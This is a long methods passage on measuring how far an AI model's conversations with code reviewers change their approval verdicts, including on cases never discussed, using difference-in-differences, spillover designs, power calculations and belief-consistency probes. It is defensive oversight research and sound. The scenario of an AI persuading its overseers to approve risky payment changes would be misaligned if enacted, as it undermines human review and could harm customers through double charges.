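Reviewers talk to each other, so the reference overseers can easily hear an argument about labels from the exposed ones. Suppose approvals of related changes rise by 20 points among exposed overseers, and by 8 among reference overseers because they heard the argument second-hand. The company will subtract the 8 and estimate the generalized change at 12 points, although the assistant was responsible for all 20. It can ask reviewers not to discuss the study, and afterwards ask whether they did.

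If that is unrealistic, it can assign whole teams at random. Reviewers in the same team may still influence one another, so ten teams of eight provide much less evidence than eighty separate people. The New Haven organizers had the same limitation because they randomized sixteen groups. Esterling, Fung and Lee developed a statistical method for measuring how much members of such groups persuade each other, separately from measurement error, in *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* (2019).

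Some reviewers will not return for their second verdicts, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who had liked the previous survey were less likely to drop out. If reviewers who disliked the assistant stay away, it will look more influential than it was. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 10 of the 34 people who began with the AI missed the second session, compared with 7 of the 34 who began without it.

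Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the full conversation, 0.8% from the single message and 2.4% from the irrelevant chat. When they repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, the conversation still reduced belief by about 12.5 points more than the irrelevant chat. The payment company can run the same analysis, but if nearly a third of its exposed reviewers drop out, the result will depend heavily on what it assumes about them. Paying reviewers for the second session and scheduling it during working hours would help more than any later correction.

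## Calculating local and general change by difference-in-differences

After collecting the second verdicts, the company has to separate the assistant's effect from the effects of everything else that happened between the two passes. *Difference-in-differences* does this by subtracting the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group.

*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarizes a well-known example, David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Card and Krueger measured fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, the comparison state, that February and November. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's removes the effect of anything that influenced both states equally, even if nobody measured it.

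The simplest version for the payment company uses only the discussed changes. Suppose the approval rate for these changes rises from 40% to 64% among exposed overseers and from 41% to 44% among reference overseers. The estimate is (64 − 40) − (44 − 41), or 21 percentage points.

### Parallel trends

The 21 points measure the effect of the conversations only if the exposed overseers would otherwise have moved by 3 points as well. This is the *parallel-trends* assumption. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines it with a subscript for time (0 before, 1 after) and a superscript 0 for the outcome a person would have without the treatment. A records whether the person was treated:

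E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

In words, the treated and untreated groups would change by the same amount on average without treatment. The groups may start at different levels, so it does not matter that one began at 40% and the other at 41%. The method also requires that the treatment has no effect before it happens. A reviewer who knew she was about to get help might judge the hard changes carelessly the first time, which is one reason to draw lots only after the first verdicts.

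Drawing lots also makes parallel trends hold on average. The company could then compare only the second verdicts, but subtracting the first ones removes chance differences in how strict the two groups were initially. If a reviewer's two ratings of the same change have a correlation of 0.7, their difference has 2 × (1 − 0.7), or 60%, of the variance of a single rating. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting adds noise.

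If managers choose who gets the assistant, the company has to defend the assumption some other way. Suppose they give it to the team with the newest reviewers, whose approval rate was already rising as they gained confidence. The rate would keep rising, and the increase would look like an effect of the assistant. The usual safeguard is a pre-trend check, which compares the two teams' approval rates over the months before the assistant was introduced.

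A pre-trend check cannot settle whether two teams' trends would have been parallel after treatment began. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes the assumption that trends are parallel in all periods from a weaker one that they are parallel only after treatment begins. The check tests the stronger assumption. Two teams with parallel trends all spring may still diverge in June for reasons unconnected with the assistant. Diverging trends in the spring also don't rule out parallel trends from June onwards.

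*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) offers another way to use the earlier months. The company calculates how much the two teams' changes differed in each past period. It needs to assume only that the typical size of these differences would have stayed the same without the assistant, not that they average zero. If the teams' changes regularly differed by 5 or 6 points from month to month, a 5-point difference after the assistant arrives is weak evidence that the assistant had an effect. A company with only one set of verdicts from before the conversations cannot make either check and has to rely on the lottery.

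### Splitting the change into three parts

The company can repeat the subtraction for each kind of case. In the invented results below, the exposed overseers discussed resending, and rounding changes are the unrelated cases. All figures are percentage-point changes in approval rates.

| Cases | Exposed overseers | Reference overseers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | +24 | +3 | +21 |
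| Related | +10 | +2 | +8 |
| Unrelated | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Reference overseers didn't discuss any changes, so the company uses the same lottery to give each of them a mock list of ten "discussed" changes. The 3 and the 2 in their column should therefore differ only by chance.

The net change on discussed cases then splits into three parts:

- 21 − 8 = 13 points are exposure-specific
- 8 − 3 = 5 points appear on related cases but not on unrelated ones
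- 3 points appear everywhere

The generalized change on related cases is 8 points. The argument about labels could explain the 5 points specific to the topic, while the other 3 probably come from greater trust in the AI or greater leniency.

This subtraction assumes that the 3 points found on rounding changes also account for 3 of the points on resending changes. That might be wrong, because a reviewer who has come to trust AI more may defer to it mainly on changes she finds hard. If resending changes are harder than rounding changes, part of the remaining 5 points is deference too. Matching the two topics for difficulty makes this less likely.

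An average can also hide whether reviewers grasped the time limit, which is what the company most wants to know. The 10-point rise on related cases might be 10 points on every kind of change. It might also combine a 16-point rise on the fourteen changes that stop within a day with a 4-point fall on the six that continue for three days, since (14 × 16 − 6 × 4) / 20 = 10. Only the second pattern suggests that reviewers grasped the limit, so the company should do the whole calculation separately for safe and unsafe changes.

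### Why undiscussed cases are not clean controls

Each exposed overseer also judged fifty changes that she never discussed. These are not a safe substitute for the reference overseers, even though the same person judged them in the same weeks, because the discussions may have shifted her verdicts on them too. Comparing discussed with related cases inside the exposed group gives 24 − 10 = 14 points. Comparing discussed cases with all fifty undiscussed ones, which rose by 6.4 points on average, gives 17.6.

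Both figures exclude any change that generalized, so they understate the conversations' effect. If reviewers applied a lesson equally everywhere, the company would find no effect. The 14 points are a reasonable estimate of the exposure-specific change, but not of the assistant's total influence.

Statisticians call this *interference*: treating one unit changes the outcome of another. Economists meet it when a policy leaks across a border. Clarke (2017), in *Estimating Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers*, derives the size of the resulting error. When spillovers reach some of the controls, the ordinary estimate is off by

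−(spillover effect) × (share of controls it reaches)

In the payment company's net figures, the conversations shifted verdicts on all fifty undiscussed changes, by 8 points on twenty of them and 3 points on the other thirty. The average shift is 5 points, so an analyst who treats all fifty as controls will get 21 − 5 = 16.

Clarke's remedy is to give units close to the treatment their own term in the model, and to compare both the treated and the close units with units farther away. Applying this to American states' bans on texting while driving, he finds that the bans changed fatal accidents in counties up to about 30 kilometres outside the states that passed them. Clarke mentions that distance can also be ideological or counted in steps through a network, and the engineers' piles of related changes would work just as well.

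This remedy only partly solves the company's problem, however. With the rounding changes as the distant units, it gives 21 − 3 = 18 points for discussed cases and 5 for related ones. Both estimates still omit the 3 points that reached every case. Clarke states that the method needs some units that the treatment did not affect, and that it cannot recover the effect if spillovers reach all the controls. A single reviewer may have no unaffected cases, so the company has to use reference overseers to find them in other people's verdicts.

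In *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021), Butts points out a second complication, which is that spillovers affect the treated units as well as the controls. Each discussed change is closely related to the nine others that the reviewer discussed, so her new verdict on it reflects both what she heard about that change and what she picked up from the other nine. The 21 points therefore do not measure the effect of discussing a single change on its own.

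### The same quantities in a randomized saturation design

Development economists have designed experiments for this situation. In a *randomized saturation* design, one lottery decides what share of each village, school or other cluster will receive a treatment, and a second decides which members receive it. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) define the effects these experiments can measure in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*. Here, each overseer corresponds to a cluster, and the thirty resending changes the overseer judges correspond to its members. A reference overseer is like a "pure control", a cluster in which no one receives the treatment.

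| Term in Baird and colleagues | Meaning for the company | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to treat | Discussed cases compared with reference overseers | 21 |
| Spillover on the non-treated | Related cases compared with reference overseers | 8 |
| Value of treatment | Discussed compared with related cases | 13 |
| Total causal effect | All thirty resending changes compared with reference overseers | 12.3 |

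The last figure is a weighted average, ⅓ × 21 + ⅔ × 8, because each exposed overseer discussed ten of the thirty. It is the figure to use for estimating how many approvals on this topic the assistant changed.

Spillovers can also be negative. Baird and colleagues describe a job training programme that creates no jobs and only shifts existing ones from untrained to trained people. Comparing the two groups in the same town would make the programme look valuable, although its total effect is zero. Something similar could happen with a reviewer who feels she should reject a certain number of changes a week. If the assistant persuades her to approve more of the changes they discussed, she may reject more of the others. Suppose approvals rise by 6 points on the ten discussed changes and fall by 3 on the twenty related ones. Comparing the two sets within the exposed group gives a difference of 9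 points, although her overall approval rate on the topic is the same as before.

The company could also vary how many changes reviewers discuss, perhaps five for some and fifteen for others. If fifteen discussions change verdicts on related cases no more than five do, reviewers probably learned the general point in the first five. A few reviewers could discuss only one change, which would show the effect of a single discussion without reinforcement from others. But Baird and colleagues prove that when outcomes within a cluster are correlated, spreading clusters over several saturations makes the estimates of the average effects less precise. A company that mainly wants to know whether change spread should therefore have every exposed reviewer discuss the same number.

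### The regression

A single regression can estimate all three parts and their margins of error. The outcome is the change in one overseer's verdict on one case, coded +1 for a switch to approval, −1 for a switch to rejection and 0 for no switch. *Exposed* is 1 for overseers who talked to the assistant. *Topic* is 1 for every resending change, discussed or related. *Discussed* is 1 only for the discussed changes or, for reference overseers, the changes on the mock list.

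change = b₀ + b₁ Topic + b₂ Discussed + Exposed × (g₀ + g₁ Topic + g₂ Discussed) + error

The b terms describe the changes among reference overseers, and each is 1 point in the example. The g terms are the interactions, which are the three parts of the effect: g₀ is the 3 points found everywhere, g₁ is the 5 points shared only with related cases, and g₂ is the 13 exposure-specific points. The six coefficients add up to the 24 points observed on discussed cases among exposed overseers.

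The error term needs more care because the 4,800 rows, from eighty reviewers each judging sixty changes, are not independent. One reviewer may have become stricter on everything after a bad week, or one change may contain a comment that explains its label so clearly that the assistant's argument works unusually well on it. Either would affect many rows at once. Reviewers and changes are also both samples, and the company wants conclusions that apply to other reviewers and to next month's code.

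Psychologists have often allowed for variation between participants but ignored variation between the items they are tested on. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of a memory researcher who averages each participant's score over a list of words and then compares the averages. This analysis allows for the chance that other participants would have scored differently, but not that other words would have given different results. Such studies report far more false effects than their significance level implies, and Judd and colleagues think this explains many failed replications.

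They recommend a mixed model, which estimates both kinds of variation together. In the notation of the R package lme4, which Judd and colleagues use, the company's version might be:

`change ~ Exposed * (Topic + Discussed) + (Topic + Discussed | overseer) + (Exposed + Exposed:Discussed | case)`

The first bracket with a vertical bar allows overseers to differ in how much they changed on each kind of case. The second allows cases to differ in how strongly the conversations affected verdicts on them. If there is too little data to estimate every term, the company can simplify the model, but it should keep a term for cases. Anyone who repeats the study should write new changes for it. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs a new sample of test materials as well as of people, so that the result does not depend on quirks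 of the original set.

### How many overseers and how many cases

Generalized change is likely to be smaller than the change on discussed cases, and it takes a surprisingly large study to detect. Combining the standard-error formula of Baird and colleagues with the extra term for cases in Judd and colleagues' model gives a rough calculation. Suppose half the overseers are exposed and each discusses a third of the cases on the topic. For the net change on related cases, the squared standard error is approximately

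(v / C) × [4r + 5(1 − r) / n] + w² / n

C is the number of overseers and n is the number of cases on the topic. The variance of a change in verdict is v, which is about 0.2 if one verdict in five switches. The correlation between one overseer's changes on different cases is r, and w measures how much the true effect varies from case to case. The table uses r = 0.1 and w = 10 points, which are guesses that a pilot study should replace. The table shows the smallest effect that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level, which is 2.8 standard errors.

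| Overseers | 30 cases on the topic | 120 cases on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 13.3 points |
| 80 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Few companies have two hundred payment reviewers, and even that many would be slightly too few to detect the 8 points in the example reliably with thirty cases. The bottom row shows that adding reviewers eventually stops helping, because more reviewers give no information about whether other resending changes would have produced the same result. In Judd and colleagues' plots for experiments with 8 or 32 test items, power likewise rises with the number of participants and then levels off, at a level that depends on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items vary.

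Few reviewers would want to judge 120 changes on one topic twice. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into groups and giving each group its own set of items. With two hundred reviewers in four groups, each group judging a different thirty changes, the smallest detectable effect falls from 8.3 points to 7.0. No reviewer does extra work, but someone has to prepare the additional changes.

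The share of overseers to leave unexposed matters less. Baird and colleagues calculate that a researcher equally interested in the direct effect and the spillover should keep between 41% and 50% of clusters as pure controls and treat half of each remaining cluster. A researcher more interested in the spillover should treat less than half of each. By that reasoning, discussing ten of thirty changes is sensible, since it leaves twenty on which to look for spillover.

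The same study will usually detect local change more easily than spread. The exposure-specific change compares cases judged by the same people, so any general drift in a reviewer's strictness cancels out. That drift remains in the generalized change, which compares different people. With eighty reviewers, thirty resending changes and the guesses above, the study has about a 98% chance of detecting the 13 exposure-specific points (if that effect also varies by 10 points between cases) and about a 49% chance of detecting the 8 points on related cases. So about half the time, the company would find a clear effect on discussed cases and no significant effect on related ones, even though the change had spread.

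### Percentage points, log-odds and ratios

Whether a change looks local can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the conversations raise approvals from 40% to 61% on discussed cases and from 85% to 93% on related cases, while reference overseers' approvals stay the same. Approvals on related cases rose by 8 percentage points, well under half the 21-point rise on discussed cases, but they also had less room to rise.

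Analysts often use *log-odds* for percentages near 0% or 100%. The log-odds of approval are the natural logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. A rise in approval from 40% to 61% moves the log-odds from −0.41 to 0.45, and a rise from 85% to 93% moves them from 1.73 to 2.59. Both are increases of about 0.85. On this scale the related cases moved as much as the discussed ones, so none of the change was exposure-specific.

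Either scale can be appropriate. Percentage points count approvals, so they are the right measure of how many risky changes might go live. Log-odds are appropriate if the conversation is assumed to have the same underlying effect on every case, which changes few verdicts where most reviewers already approve. When two groups start from different rates, parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on the other. The company has already taken the best precaution by matching discussed and related cases on their initial approval rates, so the two scales will seldom give different answers about which group moved more. Where they do, the company should report both results and not claim that the change was local.

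It also helps to use a finer outcome than approve or reject. A reviewer who already approves a change cannot switch to approving it, but her estimate of the chance that it is safe can still go from 60% to 90%. Another option is to count the faults each reviewer reports. This requires a standard model for counts, such as Poisson regression, which *A Simple Approach to Staggered Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Spillovers* (Fiorini, Lee and Pfeifer, 2024) uses to extend the spillover method.

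The company may also want a single number for how far the change spread. It could divide 8 by 21 and estimate that 38% of the change did. This kind of ratio is tolerable when the effect on discussed cases is large and well measured, but close to meaningless when that effect is small. Suppose the estimated effect of the conversations is 2 points on discussed cases and 3 on related cases, each with a standard error of 4. The ratio is 1.5, but by chance the estimate for discussed cases might have been 0.1, giving a ratio of 30, or −1, giving −3.

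The company can also test whether at least half the change spread without dividing, by subtracting half the net change on discussed cases from the net change on related ones. In the main example this gives 8 − 10.5 = −2.5 points. This estimate has an ordinary standard error and stays stable even when both changes are near zero. If its confidence interval runs from −9 to 4, the data are compatible with more than half of the change having spread, and also with much less.

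### Showing that a change stayed local

Suppose the company runs its study with eighty reviewers and finds a net change of 2 points on related cases, with a standard error of 4.1. The result is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the assistant's influence was confined to the discussed cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 10 points, so the data are consistent both with no spread and with the 8 points that the company would have called substantial spread.

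Clarke's procedure for finding how far spillovers reach has a similar weakness. It sorts the untreated units into bands by distance and adds one band at a time to the model until the newest band shows no significant effect. This is reasonable with plenty of data, but with little data the procedure may stop at the first band because no effect there could have reached significance. Units affected by spillovers would then remain in the control group.

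To support the claim that change stayed local, the company needs an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, the smallest generalized change that would matter.
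2. Test whether the change is below the upper margin, and separately whether it is above the lower one, each at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that the change is negligible only if both tests succeed. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

Suppose the margin is 4 points either way. With an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 4.1, the 90% interval runs from about −5 to 9, so the company can't conclude that the change stayed local. If the standard error is 1.1, the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8, so it can draw that conclusion. With a standard error of 0.9, the same estimate would be both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the margin, because a change can be real but too small to matter.

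The margin should be based on the consequences. If reviewers judge a thousand resending changes a year, 4 points means forty approvals that would otherwise have been rejections. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of them could charge a customer twice and how much a double charge costs to fix. Another company, whose AI system writes code for medical devices, might set its margin at half a point and find that it could never run a large enough study.

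Even the 4-point margin requires a large study. If the true change on related cases is zero, the company needs a standard error of about 1.4 points to have an 80% chance of passing the test. With thirty resending changes, variation between cases alone contributes 1.8 points, so no number of reviewers would be enough. With 120 changes, the company would need about 850 reviewers. With an 8-point margin, thirty changes and about 270 reviewers would be enough. Most companies will therefore be able to show that a widespread change in verdicts was widespread long before they could show that a local one was local. Until then, an accurate report would give the estimate with its interval, for example "2 points, and probably no more than 10".

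A rise on safe changes can cancel a fall on unsafe ones, so the company has to run the equivalence test on each kind separately. With only six unsafe changes, the estimate for that kind will rarely be precise enough to pass.

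## Writing probe questions that follow from the changed verdict

In the company's example, the conversations raised approvals of related changes by 8 points. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the rise should have been. A reviewer has good reason to extend the argument about labels if they think all the resending changes are safe or unsafe together, but little reason if they think every change needs its own check. The engineers' piles show which changes depend on the same principle, but not how strongly a particular reviewer connects them.

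The company can ask the overseer an *entailment-linked probe*, which is a question she and the AI didn't discuss but whose answer follows, certainly or probably, from her changed verdict and other things she accepts. Her own beliefs determine the expected answer, so the company can use these probes even when nobody can look up the correct answer. For the same reason, the probes test only whether her beliefs fit together, not whether they are true.

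### Building a probe

Suppose change 17 resends a payment request for up to twelve hours, and the reviewer may soon discuss it with the assistant. The company can prepare a probe in four steps:

1. State the verdict that may change as a definite claim, A. "Change 17 is fine" is too vague, but "change 17 will never charge a customer twice" will do.
2. Find out what else she accepts that bears on A. She may believe, for example, that customers who are charged twice usually complain.
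3. Derive a consequence, C, that the assistant is unlikely to mention, such as "complaints about double charges will not rise in the month after change 17 goes live".
4. Before the conversation, ask how strongly she connects A and C.

For the last step, the company asks her two questions. The first is how likely it is that complaints will not rise, supposing change 17 will never charge a customer twice. The second is how likely this is supposing the change will sometimes charge a customer twice. Her answers are the conditional probabilities P(C|A) and P(C|not A). If the company asked for them only after the conversation, she might choose numbers that fit the verdicts she had already given.

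Nobody knows yet which verdicts will change, so the company needs probes for every payment change she might discuss. It can write them as templates, since almost any such change could lead to complaints, refunds and extra safety checks. Pilot reviewers can try the templates, and the company can drop any where the reviewers see little connection between A and C.

### When the verdict guarantees the consequence

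In a strict entailment, C must be true if A is. Suppose change 17 resends for twelve hours, and change 31 is identical except that it stops after two. The reviewer accepts that if twelve hours of resending never causes a double charge, two hours won't either. Then "change 17 will never charge a customer twice" entails the same claim about change 31. She must rate the claim about change 31 at least as probable, because it is true in every situation where the claim about change 17 is true.

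She may be slightly unsure of the connecting premise, B. If A and B together entail C, her ratings should satisfy

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

If she gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.95, she should give C at least 0.65. A and B set no upper limit on C, since change 31 might be safe for other reasons.

An entailment therefore limits how low the reviewer can rate C, but doesn't always require her to change her rating. If she raises A from 0.3 to 0.7, she can consistently leave C at 0.8, but she would have to raise it if she had rated it 0.5. The company should choose consequences that pilot reviewers initially rate fairly low, or the probe will be too easy to pass. The test is cruder with yes-or-no verdicts. A reviewer who says that change 17 is safe and accepts B can't consistently say that change 31 is unsafe.

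### When the verdict only makes the consequence likelier

Most useful consequences are less certain than this. Complaints might rise because of some other fault, or stay level because the customers who were charged twice didn't notice. The rule for these cases is the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(C|A) P(A) + P(C|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the reviewer puts P(C|A) at 0.9 and P(C|not A) at 0.2, and the conversation raises her confidence in A from 0.3 to 0.7. Her rating of C should then rise from 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. As long as the two conditional probabilities stay the same, the implied change in her rating is the change in her confidence in A multiplied by the difference between those probabilities, or 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

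Suppose her rating of C actually rises from 0.41 to 0.48. The *propagation ratio* is the observed change on a probe divided by the change that the overseer's own stated beliefs imply. Here it is 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25, so her rating rose by a quarter of the implied amount. A ratio of 1 would mean that it rose by the full amount. A ratio well above 1 would mean that it rose more than her new view of change 17 could justify, which suggests that the conversation also affected her rating in some other way, perhaps by making her trust the AI that wrote the code.

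Her first rating of C may be far from 0.41. If she began at 0.65 and ended at 0.69, her final rating fits her other beliefs exactly, yet the ratio is only 0.04 / 0.28, or 0.14. The company should therefore also report how far each rating was from the level the formula implies, before and after the conversation.

Like the ratio of related to discussed change in the previous section, the propagation ratio is unstable when its denominator, the implied change, is small. It is safer to divide the total observed change over all probes and overseers by the total implied change. Both totals should include overseers whose verdicts on A barely moved. If the company keeps only overseers whose ratings of A jumped, some of those ratings will have jumped by chance, so the implied changes will be too large and the ratio too low.

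### Probes that should stay put or move the other way

A reviewer who has become more willing to agree with anything will also agree more with C. To detect this, the company needs some probes that A does not affect and others that A makes less likely. The table lists three probes about change 17, with the ratings that the reviewer's beliefs imply when A rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Consequence | If A is true | If A is false | Implied rating before | Implied rating after | Implied change |
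|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about double charges will not rise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.69 | +0.28 |
| The payment page will load more slowly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The change needs an extra check for duplicate payments | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

If all three of her ratings rise by 0.07, the complaints probe alone still gives a ratio of 0.25. But her rating of the loading time should have stayed the same, and her rating of the extra check should have fallen. She has probably just started giving higher numbers. If instead her rating of the complaints rises by 0.07, her rating of the loading time stays the same, and her rating of the extra check falls by 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 for both probes that should have moved.

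Subtracting the change on the extra-check probe from the change on the complaints probe cancels any general drift towards agreement. In the drifting case, this gives 0.07 − 0.07 = 0. In the other case, it gives 0.12, and dividing that by the implied difference of 0.48 again gives 0.25. The company should also subtract the reference overseers' changes.

### McGuire's experiment and delayed spread

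The method comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who got the idea from a physiology course he took as a graduate student. Physiologists traced the connections of the nervous system by damaging or stimulating one point and looking for effects elsewhere. McGuire thought he could trace the connections between beliefs by changing one and seeing which others changed.

In an experiment McGuire published in 1960, participants rated how probable they thought various claims were. Some of the claims formed syllogisms, in which premises together imply a conclusion. A week later, the participants read messages, presented as factual, that supported premises but did not mention a related conclusion. They rated the claims again immediately afterwards and a week after that. Belief in the unmentioned conclusion shifted at once, but only by about half as much as consistency required. By the following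 week, it had shifted by the full amount. McGuire called the initial lag "cognitive inertia".

For the payment company, this means a ratio of 0.5 on the day of the conversation would not suggest that the reviewer had failed to take the argument seriously. It is also a reason to collect some probes later. But the ratio can rise over a week without the change spreading any further. Suppose her rating of C stays at 0.48 while her confidence in A falls back from 0.7 to 0.4. The implied change in C since before the conversation is now only 0.07, which equals the observed change, so the ratio has risen from 0.25 to 1. The company should therefore ask about A again whenever it asks about C, and report the implied and observed changes as well as their ratio.

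McGuire's formula may also have exaggerated the initial shortfall. It treats belief in a conclusion as the product of the beliefs in its premises, P(A) × P(B). In the complaints example, B would be "if A, then C", which the reviewer rates at 0.9, so C should rise by 0.36, from 0.27 to 0.63. The formula ignores the chance that C is true even though A is false. The psychologist Robert Wyer later added that possibility, which turns the formula into the law of total probability and lowers the implied rise to 0.28. An observed rise of 0.07 is then a quarter of the implied rise instead of a fifth. This correction can't explain why the shortfall in McGuire's experiment disappeared within a week.

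Wyer also tested how well the fuller formula describes people. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) reviews these experiments. Participants rated each proposition from 0 to 10, and the experimenters divided the ratings by ten. The propositions concerned events in made-up stories, events that might really happen, and abstract things such as genes and personal attributes. When the experimenters changed participants' beliefs in the premises, belief in the conclusion changed as the formula predicts. The predicted rating was typically within 0.05 of the actual one, with no constants adjusted to improve the fit.

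That is impressive, but the test is easy for some propositions. The prediction always lies between P(C|A) and P(C|not A), so when someone gives 0.5 and 0.6 for these, it will be close unless their rating of C is far outside that range. Even a typical error matters for the propagation ratio. If the implied change is 0.28 and one of the reviewer's two ratings of C is off by 0.05, the ratio moves by 0.18, so one reviewer's answers to one probe are weak evidence.

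If change is slow to spread because people haven't yet thought about the beliefs together, pointing out the connection should help. Holt and Watts (1969) studied how drawing attention to such logical links affects persuasion, and Wyer and Albarracin cite their 1970 paper among the evidence that people try to keep their beliefs logically consistent. Just before the probes, the company could remind a random half of its exposed reviewers to consider what else their new verdicts would affect. If the reminder raises the ratio, inattention caused at least part of the shortfall.

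Even people who fully accept a claim may not reach a ratio of 1, so the company needs a realistic baseline. It can use the ratio for reviewers who read the assistant's factual claims in a plain memo. If that ratio is 0.5 and the ratio for reviewers who talked to the assistant is 0.25, the conversation produced verdicts less connected to the reviewers' other beliefs than the facts alone did. If both ratios are 0.25, the low ratio is no reason to blame the conversation.

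### Questions that create consistency

Asking someone about linked beliefs can make those beliefs more consistent, even without new information. McGuire named this the *Socratic effect*. He argued that people hold inconsistent beliefs because they do not think about them together, and that questions asked close together draw attention to the conflict.

Wyer and Albarracin report that Rosen and Wyer confirmed the effect in 1972. Participants answered questions about linked propositions twice, a week apart, and their answers were more consistent the second time. This casts some doubt on McGuire's evidence for delayed spread. His participants also rated linked claims repeatedly, so the questions may have caused part of the shift that appeared after a week.

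Question order matters too. Henninger and Wyer found in 1976 that consistency increased between sessions only if people had rated the conclusion before the premises in the first session. People who rated the premises first were already consistent in that session. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that it may be easier to adjust a conclusion to fit the premises than the reverse, so people who had just rated the premises could make the adjustment while rating the conclusion.

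This is a problem for the payment company, because the method depends on asking the reviewer beforehand how she connects A and C. Subtracting the reference overseers' changes does not solve it. Those overseers answer the same questions, but their confidence in A has not risen, so the questions give them no reason to raise their confidence in C.

The company can instead ask only a random half of the exposed reviewers about the links beforehand. The others first see the probes after the conversation, and reference overseers who also had no earlier questions provide an estimate of how they would have rated C without it. In the final session, everyone rates C first, then A, and then the links. Suppose C rises by 0.17 among reviewers who answered the link questions beforehand and by 0.07 among the rest, while A rises by the same amount in both halves. With an implied change of 0.28, the ratios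 are 0.61 and 0.25. The lower ratio is the better guide to ordinary work, where nobody asks such questions before a review. The company has no earlier link answers from the reviewers in that half, so it must use the other half's average conditional probabilities and can calculate a ratio only for the group, not for each person.

The same comparison would reveal another side effect. McGuire reported in 1964 that people whose belief had already been attacked once were better at resisting later attacks, even ones that used different arguments. He thought the first attack had led them to practise defending the belief. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that it may also have led them to remove inconsistencies, which made their beliefs harder to change. If so, the link questions might make a reviewer less open to the assistant's argument, and A would rise less in the half that answered them beforehand.

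Reviewers may also differ in how much the questions affect them. In a study from 2000, Norenzayan and Kim found the Socratic effect among Western participants but not among Asian ones. A company with offices in several countries should therefore draw lots separately in each office, and should not treat a lower ratio in one office as proof that reviewers there understood less.

Even a single probe prompts some thinking. Wyer and Hartwick showed this in 1984 with pairs of statements, each a cause and its consequence, such as "trucks carrying heavy cargo destroy highway paving" and "the weight limit on truck cargo may be decreased". Participants read the statements in a mixed-up list and then judged how likely some of them were. Those who judged a consequence tended to link it with its cause, so that several days later, recalling one helped them recall the other, but those who judged a cause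 formed no such link. People seem to look for reasons when they judge whether something is true, not for what would follow from it.

The reviewer's new verdict on change 17 may therefore never lead her to think about complaints, but a question about complaints will probably remind her of change 17. Because a probe can prompt her in this way, the company should also keep ordinary related cases in the study and let each reviewer answer a given probe only once after the conversation.

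### Rejecting a premise

A reviewer who accepts A and sees that it implies C can restore consistency by accepting C, giving up A, or deciding that the two are less closely connected than she thought. Only accepting C raises the propagation ratio, but the other responses may be more sensible.

Suppose C is the claim that change 44, which keeps resending for three days, will never charge a customer twice. Before the conversation, the reviewer thinks that all resending changes are much alike, so she again puts P(C|A) at 0.9 and P(C|not A) at 0.2. The assistant explains that change 17 is safe because it stops before the bank deletes the label. She raises her rating of A to 0.7, but she also sees that the explanation does not cover change 44, so she lowers P(C|A) to 0.6. Her rating of C should now be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48, and that is the rating she gives. The ratio is 0.25 by her old links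 and 1 by her new ones, so the low figure is a sign that she has learned something about how A bears on C.

She could have produced the same numbers for a worse reason. If she didn't want to approve change 44 no matter what the assistant said, she might have weakened the link to avoid approving it.

To correct for this, the company can ask her about A and the links again after she has answered the probes, and calculate the ratio once with her earlier answers and once with her later ones. It can also ask her why a link changed, and test her reason. If the reason is the time limit, she should weaken the link for other changes that resend for three days and keep it for those that stop within a day. If she instead weakens it wherever she would otherwise have to change a verdict, the time limit is probably an excuse.

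### Consequences people want to believe

The reviewer might rate "complaints will not rise" highly because she wants it to be true. William and Claire McGuire studied such tendencies in research published in 1991. When they asked people to say whatever came to mind about a possible event, such as an increase in ticket prices for university sports, more than 65% of the responses were reasons it might happen or consequences it might have. The McGuires expected people to think of reasons why a desirable event would happen and why an undesirable one would not. They also expected people to think of good consequences for events that seemed likely.

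According to Wyer and Albarracin, people's spontaneous responses supported these two ideas less convincingly than some of the McGuires' other hypotheses, but later experiments with different methods confirmed them. In one line of work, Albarracin and Wyer found that people who had come to favour a behaviour because of unrelated feelings became more confident that it would have consequences they wanted. A pleasant conversation with an assistant might similarly affect a reviewer's view of change 17.

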